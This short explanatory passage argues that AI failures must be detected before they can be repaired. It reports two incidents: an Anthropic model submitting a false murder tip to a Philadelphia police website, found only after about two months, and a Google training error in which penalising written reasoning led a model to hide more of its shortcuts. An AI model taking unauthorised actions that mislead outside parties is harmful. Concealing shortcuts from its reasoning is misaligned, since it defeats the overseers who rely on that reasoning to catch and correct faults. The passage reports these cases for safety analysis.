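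No repairer can correct a failure it doesn't detect. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked it as spam, so the tip probably did little harm. But about two months passed before Anthropic detected and reported it, and the police called the delay "unacceptable", according to *Fortune*.

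A system that repeated such an action daily would have done so about 60 times before anyone started a repair. Restoring an earlier version of the model would not have withdrawn the tips, because the police already had them.

A repair can also make the remaining failures harder to detect. Google described such a case in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During training, it accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have seen what looked like a successful repair while missing a larger share of the shortcuts than before. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes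 in its reasoning.
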